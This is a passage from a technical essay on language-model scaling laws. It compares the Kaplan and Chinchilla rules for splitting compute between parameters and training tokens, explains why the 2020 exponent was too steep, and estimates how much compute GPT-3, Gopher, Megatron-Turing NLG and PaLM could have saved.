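N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are fitted constants, and α_N/α_D is about 0.74. If D is the number of tokens used in training, this loss is lowest for a fixed compute budget C = 6ND when D grows as N^0.74. Compute then grows as N^1.74, so the best model size grows as C^0.57, which is much closer to the Chinchilla rule's C^0.5 than to the Kaplan rule's C^0.73.

With the constants from the 2020 paper, the dataset equation gives about 560 billion parameters and 740 billion tokens at PaLM's compute budget, or 1.3 tokens per parameter. The Kaplan rule, as Gundlach and colleagues convert it, gives 2.3 trillion parameters and 0.08 tokens per parameter. Ho and colleagues say that GPT-3 and PaLM, with about 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter, were close to what the Kaplan scaling laws recommend. This is true of the dataset equation but not of the Kaplan rule, which suggests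 that Ho and colleagues used the dataset equation.

The numbers fit this explanation fairly well:

| Calculation | GPT-2 scale | PaLM scale |
|---|---|---|
| Milder allocation, original constants | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | 1.75 | 4 |
| Milder allocation, refitted constants | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, revised | 1.25 | 1.6 |

The calculated rows assume about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2. The agreement is not exact, and confirming the explanation would require the code behind the published figures. But the explanation accounts for both the low estimates and the size of the later revision, which is about what switching from the original to the refitted constants would produce. If it is right, 26 and 4 differ because they use different baselines, and the lower figure is the saving for a developer who had followed the milder allocation.

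The revision also changes how much progress the rebalancing represents. In a summary of the March 2024 version, Ho and colleagues equated the rebalancing with 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. That is a twofold to fourfold gain if the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At the same pace, a 1.6-fold gain equals between five and six months of progress.

The same milder baseline may lie behind a forum estimate that Chinchilla's gain was 1.6 to 2 for the models of the day. In *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (2023), johnswentworth guessed that Chinchilla "must have been a factor-of-4 compute-equivalent improvement at least". A later reply gave the lower figure, based on the corrected Chinchilla formula, but showed no working. The milder allocation with refitted constants gives gains in that range, 1.8 at PaLM's budget and 2.0 at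 2 × 10^25 FLOP. With the Kaplan rule as the baseline, the refitted formula gives gains in that range only at budgets of about 10^22 FLOP or a little less.

### Errors in counting parameters

The formula also depends on the sizes of the models it was fitted to, which are uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the parameter counts that Hoffmann and colleagues listed for 50 models with the counts implied by the listed layers and widths. None matched. The discrepancy averaged 7.4 percent and reached 15.2 percent. A parameter-counting formula with five blocks of attention parameters per layer, instead of the standard four, reproduces 44 of the 50 listed sizes.

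Schaeffer and colleagues then refitted the loss formula with each of the three sets of counts. The constants barely changed, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. At 10^23 FLOP, a 15 percent error in the best model size would change the gain by about a fifth, which is less than the effect of rounding β.

They also deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see which errors would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor mostly changes A, so the best ratio shifts but stays the same across compute budgets. Random errors mainly widen the uncertainty. Adding the same number of parameters to every model affects the result more, because it changes small models by a large percentage and large models hardly at all. So does a bias that stretches or compresses the range of sizes. Both change α, which makes the best ratio drift as compute grows.

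When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the models' parameter counts by up to about 40 million in either direction, α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. This is an extreme test, since their smallest model has only 42 million parameters. With β at its refitted value, the best model size would grow as C^0.65 at the lowest α and as C^0.43 at the highest. At C^0.65, the Kaplan rule's error in model size would grow only as C^0.08, so the gain would grow much more slowly with the budget than it does in the table.

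Kaplan and colleagues made a similar mistake in 2020 when they left embedding parameters out of their count of model size. These parameters store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model. Leaving them out partly explains why the Kaplan rule differs from the Chinchilla rule. Such a mistake changes how the estimated gain grows with compute, so a modest error among small models can become a large one at frontier budgets.

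### Extrapolating beyond the fitted models

At large compute budgets, the Kaplan rule calls for models bigger than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, with very little training text for their size. Applying the formula to these models therefore requires extrapolation in both model size and the ratio of text to size, and the formula is a poor fit for the few runs that resemble them.

Besiroglu and colleagues found a group of runs in the reconstructed data, at around 10^19 FLOP, with losses up to 70 percent higher than those of other models with similar compute. They left the five worst, which had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, out of their main fit. At a ratio of 0.4, the refitted formula predicts a loss only about 11 percent above the best for that compute budget. Above about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, so most of the table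 concerns allocations like those the formula could not fit.

These runs are weak evidence that the Kaplan rule wastes more compute than the formula implies. Each used less than about a billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards, and Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain why the losses were so high. A run that short has few training steps, and its loss may be high for reasons that would not affect a run of 75 billion tokens.

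Including the five runs in the fit raises β to 0.452 and B to 12,530, which reduces the gain further, to 2.7 at 10^23 FLOP and 15 at 10^26. The formula can fit very high losses at very small amounts of text only by making the data term steeper, which lowers that term at tens of billions of tokens. The standard error of B in this fit is about five times B, so these gains deserve little confidence. The five runs seem to count against the Kaplan rule, yet including them improves its calculated performance, which is a reason to doubt the formula for models trained on so little text.

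Small errors in loss also matter more at larger compute budgets, where much less reducible loss remains. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the published chart only to within about 0.01. If the predicted loss of the Kaplan-rule run is 0.01 too low, the true gain is about 20% larger at 10^23 FLOP and more than 50% larger at 10^26.

A different formula might extrapolate better. In the Chinchilla formula, doubling the text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a huge one. In the 2020 dataset equation, an outer exponent couples the model-size and data terms, so the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) combines this coupling with Chinchilla-style exponents and compares the resulting formula with the Chinchilla formula on runs outside the fitted range. In the Farseer set of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three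 times that of the coupled formula for larger models (1.48 against 0.47) and a little over twice as large for larger datasets.

Calculating the gain requires the first kind of extrapolation, to much larger models trained on an amount of text within the fitted range. When both quantities lay outside that range, the coupled formula had almost no advantage, with an error of 2.32 against 2.46 for the Chinchilla formula. But when the fit used only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the Chinchilla formula's error in that case was about six times as large. These figures give the size of the errors but not their direction, so they don't show whether the gain calculated with the Chinchilla formula is too high or too low.

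Research on fitting methods suggests that the question is unlikely to be settled soon. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that the choice of formula, training set-up, evaluation and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) relates the problem to the Rashomon effect, in which many different models describe the same data about equally well. Formulas that agree on runs with around 20 tokens per parameter may disagree widely on runs with 0.1.

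The evidence is better for the other side of the comparison, the run that divides its compute well between parameters and tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues point to later fits by the developers of Google's PaLM 2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek, which also found that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion. The DeepSeek team found that the best ratio has fewer tokens per parameter when the text is of higher quality. The best model for a given amount of compute is then larger, so models sized by the Kaplan rule are less oversized and the shift to Chinchilla saves less compute.

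One could test the uncertain side directly by training a model of 222 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens and comparing it with runs on the same text that divide their compute well between parameters and tokens. Training the 222-billion-parameter model would take about a third of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3.

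## Training experiments that test the two rules

Hoffmann and colleagues ran two direct tests of the rules. They trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, and they trained a smaller pair of models with 10^21 FLOP each. Both times, the model with fewer parameters and more text did better. Because each test compared models at equal compute, neither measures the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much less compute the Chinchilla rule needs to reach the same result.

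### Chinchilla against Gopher

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, and DeepMind trained it on nearly five times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues report higher scores for Chinchilla on almost every test they tried:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension, harder set) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
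| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects and four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. But we can convert its 7.6-point lead on MMLU into a compute saving only if we know how fast the score rises with compute. To measure that saving, DeepMind would have had to train smaller versions of Chinchilla until one matched Gopher, then compare the training compute of the two models.

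The two models differ in more than size and amount of training text. For Chinchilla, DeepMind also switched from the Adam optimizer to the newer AdamW, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and slightly changed the tokenizer and the mix of texts. In a side experiment with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimizer and the more precise copy clearly lowered the loss. Some of Chinchilla's lead therefore comes from better training methods, though no experiment shows how much at 70 billion parameters.

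A rough calculation suggests that these other changes could matter. On the web-text part of the Pile, a public collection of texts, Chinchilla's loss is 0.667 bits per byte and Gopher's is 0.691. At about four bytes per token, the difference is nearly 0.07 in the units of loss used here. The loss formula predicts a difference from the allocations alone of 0.026 with the refitted constants or 0.057 with the original ones, equivalent to a gain of about 2 or 4, respectively. The measured difference would correspond to a gain of 5 or 6, but that figure includes the effect of the new optimizer and still relies on the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that a model trained on more text is more likely to have seen parts of the test text, which would favor Chinchilla on this kind of measure.

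Gopher is also smaller than the Kaplan rule recommends. At Gopher's compute budget, the rule as Gundlach and colleagues convert it gives about 800 billion parameters, or about 480 billion if the budget is halved first. A model of either size would have been trained on even less text than Gopher, so the comparison tests a milder imbalance between parameters and text than the one behind the large calculated gains.

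### The test at 10^21 FLOP

The smaller experiment is much better controlled. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out the best model size for 10^21 FLOP under each rule and trained a model close to each size, with 4.74 billion parameters for the Kaplan rule and 2.80 billion for their own. Both models had the same depth-to-width ratio, batch size and peak learning rate. This budget allows about 35 billion tokens for the larger model and about 60 billion for the smaller one. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

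The result confirms which way the Kaplan rule errs, but the error is small at this budget. One model is only 1.7 times the size of the other, and the loss formula predicts that their losses differ by about 0.01 to 0.02, which is equivalent to saving 10 to 20 percent of the compute. The paper plots the two training curves but does not convert the gap between them into compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable large-scale runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, and no tests at intermediate scales. Their paper therefore provides no direct experimental evidence that the gain grows with the compute budget, the point that matters most for frontier training.

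### The first explanation for Kaplan's exponent

The experiments that explain why the 2020 rule was wrong are much more thorough. The first explanation was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise the learning rate from near zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually. The loss falls noticeably as the rate comes down, so a run does best if the decay finishes when the run does. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the run.

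Kaplan and colleagues generally used one learning-rate schedule for all models, designed for runs of 250,000 steps. They used the loss at many points along each run to estimate what a smaller budget would have achieved. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than those of a run planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs look less effective than they are and contributed to the steep exponent for model size. Kaplan and colleagues had checked different schedules and found that they made little difference at convergence, the point where further training no longer helps. But their allocation rule depends on runs that stop well before convergence.

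*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of this explanation, attributing the error to extrapolating from early training instead of from converged runs. Stopping early cannot be the cause by itself, since a run with 20 tokens per parameter also stops well short of convergence. The learning-rate explanation is more plausible, and researchers can test it by giving every run its own schedule.

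### Correcting the 2020 method step by step

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) ran that test as part of a larger reconstruction in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They used two datasets, OpenWebText2, which resembles the text Kaplan and colleagues used, and RefinedWeb, which is closer to the web text in Chinchilla's training data. At each of 12 compute budgets up to about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, they found the model size with the lowest loss, and they fitted the exponent that relates the best size to compute.

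They began by copying the main features of the 2020 set-up and then removed the suspected faults one at a time:

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
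| Tuned optimizer, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The replication's exponent is well above the Kaplan rule's 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues reported two exponents. Their raw result was 0.88, which fell to 0.73 when they restated compute as the minimum needed with very small batches.

**The last layer.** The last layer of a language model turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer and the input embedding parameters out of their counts of parameters and compute because the trends for models of different depths then lined up better. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the last layer accounts for more than 90 percent of the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained and about 8 percent of the largest.

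Leaving out the layer makes small models' size and training compute look lower than they are. Suppose the best model is really 10 times larger when the compute budget is 100 times larger, which is an exponent of 0.5. If the share of parameters counted is three times as high for the large model as for the small one, size appears to increase 30-fold and compute 300-fold, and the exponent becomes 0.6. Including the layer lowered the measured exponent to about 0.70.

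**Warmup.** Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, that is at least as much text as the best run should use in total. These models learn slowly during the warmup, so they need extra text to make up for it. The amount of text that appears best is therefore too high at small budgets and grows too slowly as budgets increase, which leaves most of the additional compute for parameters. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warmup to one token per parameter, the exponent fell to 0.60.

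They checked this choice with a 108-million-parameter model trained on about 2.1 billion tokens. The loss varied only between 3.528 and 3.546 for warmups of 0.25 to 8 tokens per parameter. It rose to 3.586 with a warmup of 16 tokens per parameter, which is close to the length of the 2020 warmup.

**Learning-rate decay.** In the copied set-up, the learning rate was scheduled to reach zero after 131 billion tokens. The best runs used at most 10 billion, so their learning rate fell by less than 1.5 percent. Porian and colleagues then matched each run's schedule to its length. This removed the cause proposed by Hoffmann and colleagues, but it lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

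**Optimizer tuning.** A batch is the text the model processes before each parameter update. With the fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, the best runs for small models lasted only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues used 642 runs to find better batch sizes, learning rates and values of β2, which controls how long the optimizer averages over past updates. The tuned batch was about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model and 1.3 million for the largest. With these settings and a constant learning rate, the exponent was 0.50 on RefinedWeb and 0.52 on OpenWebText2. Extrapolating the RefinedWeb result to Chinchilla's budget gives a best model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size.

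The last set-up produces the Chinchilla rule without any decay, so matching the decay to each run is not necessary for getting that rule. The training text is not the main cause of the difference between the two rules either, since both datasets give similar exponents, and Hoffmann and colleagues had already found exponents of 0.50 on another web dataset and 0.53 on computer code.

Porian and colleagues then restored two of the faults, the long warmup and the missing last layer, while keeping the tuned optimizer. The exponent was 0.72, close to the published 0.73. This is the most informative result for the Kaplan rule as developers knew it. Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted for the batch size, so the warmup and the missing layer are enough to explain the rest of the error.

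Porian and colleagues chose their settings using runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the result toward that ratio. They estimated that using ideal settings at every ratio would change the exponent by less than 0.032 and move it further from Kaplan's. Researchers outside the original team cannot repeat the analysis on the 2020 runs because, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, the raw data are not public. That paper instead uses 238 loss measurements from Porian and colleagues' copy of the 2020 method.

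### An explanation from parameter counting alone

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) argue, mostly by algebra, for a simpler explanation: most of the error comes from leaving out embedding parameters while studying small models.

If a transformer keeps the same proportions as it grows, its embedding parameters increase with its width, while its other parameters increase with the cube of its width. The embedding parameters therefore grow as the cube root of the rest. From the published sizes of the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, Pearce and Song estimated

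total parameters = n + 47,491 × n^(1/3)

where n is the number of non-embedding parameters. Embeddings make up half of the total when n is about 10 million. By this formula, they make up more than 80 percent of the total when n is 1 million, and less than 5 percent when it is 1 billion.

Pearce and Song put this relationship into the Chinchilla loss formula. They simulated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, the range that Kaplan and colleagues covered, and fitted the exponent using the Kaplan team's counting method. They got 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. The simulated models follow the Chinchilla rule by construction, so counting this way could produce a Kaplan-like exponent from data that support Chinchilla.

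Under this way of counting, the true exponent relating the best n to compute changes with model size. It is about 0.76 for extremely small models, rises a little where embedding and other parameters are similar in number, and then falls toward 0.51 for large models. A single power law fitted to the small models misses this fall.

They also trained five models with between 0.8 and 4.6 million parameters on up to 524 million tokens. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Changing the training schedule mattered less. With the best learning rate for each model, the exponent was 0.49 without decay, 0.46 with one decay schedule per model and 0.49 with six separately planned runs per model. Using the same learning rate for every model raised the exponent to 0.58.

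These models are tiny, and the experiment used about a thousandth of the compute that Porian and colleagues used. The close match to 0.73 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exponent in this range depends on which model sizes the researcher includes. The experiment still shows that counting alone can produce an error of the right size in very small models.

### Where the two explanations differ

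Both teams find that the counting method matters, that learning-rate decay matters little for the exponent, and that the learning rate needs tuning for each model. But Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of the gap between 0.50 and 0.73 to counting, while Porian and colleagues also attribute part of it to the long warmup.

Pearce and Song consider the omission of embedding parameters, while Porian and colleagues consider the omission of the last layer, since looking up an embedding takes almost no computation. In models that use the same table of numbers for the embedding and the last layer, these are the same parameters.

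Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different ranges of model sizes. The simulation starts at 790 parameters, where embeddings are almost the whole model, and the reconstruction starts at 5 million. The more very small models an analysis includes, the more the counting error can explain. The contribution of each correction also depends on the order in which researchers make the corrections. When Porian and colleagues restored the old faults with a tuned optimizer, they restored the warmup and the missing layer together, so that result does not isolate the effect of counting.

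Pearce and Song describe the other team's findings as complementary to their own. The reconstruction is the better guide to what happened in 2020, because its experiments roughly match the original compute budget and include the warmup. On either account, the faults matter less as models grow. The last layer is a negligible share of a large model, a fixed warmup is a small part of a long run, and large models are less sensitive to their settings. If Kaplan and colleagues had trained larger models with the same methods, they would probably have found a lower exponent.

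### Better tuning and better allocation

Porian and colleagues compared the lowest loss at each compute budget before and after each correction. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each reduced the loss by up to 0.5 at small budgets, but neither made much difference at larger ones.

A loss reduction of 0.5 is hard to interpret across scales. At the smallest budget, about 10^16 FLOP, it equals roughly a twofold saving in compute under the refitted Chinchilla formula, though that budget is well below the range in which the formula was fitted. At 10^23 FLOP, a reduction of 0.5 would be more than twice the reducible loss of a run that divides its compute well between parameters and data, so the same gain could not simply carry over to that scale.

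As the compute budget grows, better tuning therefore saves less and better allocation saves more. Kaplan and colleagues used poor settings for small models, which led them to a rule that worked badly for large ones. A developer who followed that rule at 10^24 FLOP would have wasted compute on too many parameters even with a perfectly tuned training run.

An experiment that compares the whole 2020 method with the whole 2022 method would mix the savings from the warmup and optimizer with the savings from rebalancing model size and data. At 10^17 FLOP it would find a large gain, mostly from the warmup and optimizer, and that gain would shrink at somewhat larger budgets. Anyone who attributed the gain to rebalancing would conclude that rebalancing matters less at scale, but according to the calculations, it matters more. A fair test has to tune both sides equally well and change only the allocation.

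Unlike the other two training fixes, learning-rate decay barely changes the best model size, but it lowers the loss by more as the compute budget grows. Hoffmann and colleagues were right that a well-matched schedule improves a model, but the schedule does not explain the difference between the two rules.

### The missing experiment

Gundlach and colleagues and Ho and colleagues calculated the gain rather than measuring it. Measuring it would require training models under the Kaplan rule at several large compute budgets, training models that divide compute well between model size and data at a series of smaller budgets on the same text, and finding where the losses match. No published study appears to have done this.

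The nearest recent work is *Skaling*, by researchers at Meta. It uses two grids of training runs that vary both model size and amount of text. The larger grid, called Farseer, has 404 runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, 1 to 512 billion tokens and up to 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The researchers' own grid has 134 runs, with the learning rate and batch size tuned for each combination. Both grids include runs that balance model size and text and runs that heavily favor one over the other, but the paper uses them to compare loss formulas and does not compare the two rules at equal loss.

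Someone could use the Farseer runs to measure the gain at modest budgets. The Kaplan rule gives a 6.4-billion-parameter model at about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.6 × 10^21 if the budget is halved first, so the Farseer grid covers the rule up to roughly that budget. The calculated gain there is still below 2, so the runs would be useful for checking the formula but would only weakly test the much larger gains at the frontier.

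The Farseer runs hint that those calculated gains are too low. In these runs, increasing model size and text together lowers the loss by more than their separate effects would suggest. The Chinchilla formula has no term for this interaction, so it tends to predict too low a loss for lopsided runs relative to balanced ones. If the pattern continues at larger scales, the Kaplan rule wastes more compute than the formula implies.

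A first real test would take about a tenth of GPT-3's training compute. It would need one Kaplan-rule run at 10^22 FLOP, with about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or about 25 billion parameters and 67 billion tokens with the halved budget. The gain calculated in the previous section for that scale is between 1.4 and 3.4, depending on the constants and the reading of the rule. Four runs between 2 × 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, with compute divided well between parameters and tokens, would therefore cover the range in which the losses should match. Repeating the test at 10^23 FLOP, where the calculated gains run from 2.2 to 7.3, would show whether the gain grows as fast as the formula predicts.

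## How language models were really sized, 2020 to 2026

The large calculated gains assume that developers followed the Kaplan rule exactly, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they assume developers followed the Kaplan rule and then the Chinchilla rule, and that for many models it is unclear which recipe was used. Published model sizes allow a more direct calculation of how much compute developers could have saved by switching from their chosen allocation to the best one.

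### Four large models from 2020 to 2022

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, and *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's Gopher. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) gives the figures for Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists those for Google's PaLM. The compute for Megatron-Turing NLG is calculated as 6ND. The last two columns show what the Kaplan rule prescribes for the same compute, using Gundlach and colleagues' conversion.

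| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan rule: parameters | Kaplan rule: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 510 billion | 100 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 800 billion | 120 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 1.1 trillion | 130 billion |
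| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.3 trillion | 180 billion |

All four models are smaller than the rule prescribes, by a factor of two for Megatron-Turing NLG and more than four for PaLM. Halving the budget first, to match Kaplan and colleagues' definition of compute, brings the rule closer to the models' real sizes. It gives about 640 billion parameters and 220 billion tokens for Megatron-Turing NLG, close to what Microsoft and NVIDIA trained. For GPT-3 it gives 310 billion parameters, still nearly twice the real number, and for PaLM 1.4 trillion.

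Published token counts sometimes disagree. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 325 billion tokens for Gopher, while Rae and colleagues report 300 billion. The difference is much larger for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion training tokens for it, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 674 billion. If the second figure is right, LaMDA had almost five tokens per parameter and was already fairly close to the best allocation before the Chinchilla paper came out.

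### What the developers could have saved

The gain calculation for a real model is the same as before, but uses the model's actual N and D instead of the Kaplan rule's. For GPT-3, the refitted constants give a reducible loss of 0.191. A model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the gain is 1.6.

The next table compares the gain from each real allocation with the gain from a hypothetical one that follows the Kaplan rule at the same budget.

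| Model | Real allocation, original constants | Kaplan rule, original constants | Real allocation, refitted constants | Kaplan rule, refitted constants | Kaplan rule with halved budget, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.0 | 11 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Gopher | 3.9 | 14 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 6.3 | 17 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| PaLM | 3.6 | 26 | 1.7 | 10 | 5.0 |

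With the refitted constants, which fit the data better, these developers could have saved between 40 and 65 percent of their compute. The saving did not grow steadily with the compute budget. PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3, yet the potential gain was almost the same because the two models had similar ratios of training tokens to parameters. Under the strict Kaplan rule, the gain would have nearly doubled over the same range.

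Estimating the gains for real allocations also requires less extrapolation than estimating them for the strict Kaplan rule. All four models are much larger than the 16-billion-parameter models in the experiments behind the formula, but they were trained on at least 0.5 tokens per parameter. At the same budgets, the strict Kaplan rule gives fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, a range where the formula could not fit the measured losses.

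The formula does not reproduce the absolute loss of these models. With either set of constants, it predicts a loss of 1.99 for Megatron-Turing NLG, whose developers measured 1.85 on their own validation text. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the developers used a different tokenizer and mix of text from those used to fit the formula. The estimated gain assumes only that the trade-off between model size and amount of training text carries over to these models.

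Chinchilla's results provide a rough check on the refitted formula. The formula predicts that a run can match Megatron-Turing NLG with about a third as much compute if it divides that compute well between model size and training data. Chinchilla used about two thirds as much, so it should have won easily, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that it beat Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla's better optimizer also helped, as did the other model's overlong learning rate schedule. Microsoft and NVIDIA planned to lower the learning rate over 340 billion tokens but stopped training at 270 billion. This made the schedule 26 percent longer than the run, just past the point where Hoffmann and colleagues saw clearly worse results.

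### Why so many models saw 300 billion tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* cites the Kaplan paper as the reason to train "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". OpenAI took from it a general preference for larger models, but did not use its rule to choose a model size for each compute budget. It trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The smallest had 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest 1.7.

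DeepMind did the same with the Gopher family, training six models from 44 million to 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. AI21 Labs' 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 was also trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the common figure to the Kaplan paper and to GPT-3's training set-up. When developers keep the amount of text fixed, all additional compute goes into parameters, so model size grows even faster with compute than under the Kaplan rule. Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3, with three times as many parameters and a tenth less text.

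A shortage of text does not explain the choice to train on so few tokens. OpenAI had about 500 billion tokens and used less than half of its largest source, a filtered collection of web pages. DeepMind trained Gopher on only 12.8 percent of the tokens it had collected. Megatron-Turing NLG is a less clear case, because its dataset held 339 billion tokens and training for longer would have meant repeating more of them.

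GPT-3 and PaLM are closer to the milder allocation from Kaplan and colleagues' equation for limited datasets, which pairs a 175-billion-parameter model with about 310 billion tokens. The match for GPT-3 could be a coincidence, because OpenAI also trained the seven smaller GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens. Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were trained on fewer tokens than the equation gives for models of their size, about 440 billion and 710 billion respectively.

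From GPT-3 to PaLM, parameters grew roughly as C^0.54, which is closer to the Chinchilla rule's exponent than to the Kaplan rule's 0.73, although both models had far too few tokens per parameter. Google announced PaLM within days of the Chinchilla paper, so its developers had presumably decided how to split compute between parameters and tokens without knowing that result. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they are evidence against the idea that developers would have kept following the Kaplan rule as compute grew.

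Even engineers trying to make still larger models practical assumed more text than the Kaplan rule required. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) estimates that training a trillion-parameter model on an assumed 450 billion tokens would take 84 days on 3,072 of NVIDIA's A100 chips. The Kaplan rule pairs a trillion parameters with about 130 billion tokens, or 260 billion with the halved budget.

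Some researchers used the Kaplan rule as a minimum for training data. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes experiments done to prepare for a model with more than 100 billion parameters. The team trained test models with 1.3 billion parameters on 112 billion tokens, and noted that this was significantly above the threshold Kaplan and colleagues considered optimal. Under the Kaplan rule, the same compute would have trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens.

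### How developers sized models before 2020

Before the Kaplan paper, developers mostly trained smaller models on more text for their size. A table in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives estimates for several of them:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 355 million | 250 billion | 700 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2 trillion | 5,600 |
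| T5-11B | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 91 |

These token counts include repeated passes over the same text. Unlike GPT-3, which predicts every next token, BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in hidden words, which make up about 15 percent of the text, so they make far fewer predictions per token. T5 splits its network into two halves, and each token passes through only one of them. The Chinchilla formula does not cover such models. If it did apply to RoBERTa-Large, a run that divided compute well between model size and data could match that model with about one eleventh of the compute. That figure is too rough to use as an estimate, but RoBERTa-Large was clearly too small for its budget, whereas GPT-3 was too large.

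OpenAI's comparison shows how the approach to sizing models changed. RoBERTa-Large and the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 each took about 50 petaflop/s-days to train, but the GPT-3 version has nearly eight times as many parameters and was trained on less than a sixth as much text.

GPT-2, from 2019, is the better comparison because it predicts the next token, as GPT-3 does. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) estimates, by scaling down from the size of GPT-3's dataset, that GPT-2's training text contained about 28 billion tokens. A single pass over that text would give the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio. But OpenAI may have gone over the text several times. A common estimate of GPT-2's training compute, 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, would mean about 170 billion tokens, or six passes and 110 tokens per parameter. The refitted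 formula then gives a gain of about 1.3, if repeated text is counted as being as useful as new text.

The period of very large models trained on little text was therefore short. It began with GPT-3 in May 2020 and was ending by the spring of 2022. How much progress developers made in allocating compute depends on the starting model. There was little or none from GPT-2 to Chinchilla, but a gain of 1.6 to 2.9 times from GPT-3 or Megatron-Turing NLG, which reflects how quickly developers corrected a recent mistake.

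### Small models trained on trillions of tokens

After 2022, many developers moved past the Chinchilla ratio in the other direction. They trained small models on far more text than the ratio recommends, and knowingly spent more training compute than they needed to. The reason is the cost of running the model afterward. If users send and receive T tokens over the model's lifetime, at about 2N operations each, the total compute is

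6ND + 2NT

The Chinchilla rule minimizes only training compute. A smaller model also needs less compute for inference, so the best model size falls as expected use rises. Hoffmann and colleagues already named this as an advantage of Chinchilla, which takes much less compute to run than Gopher and fits on smaller hardware.

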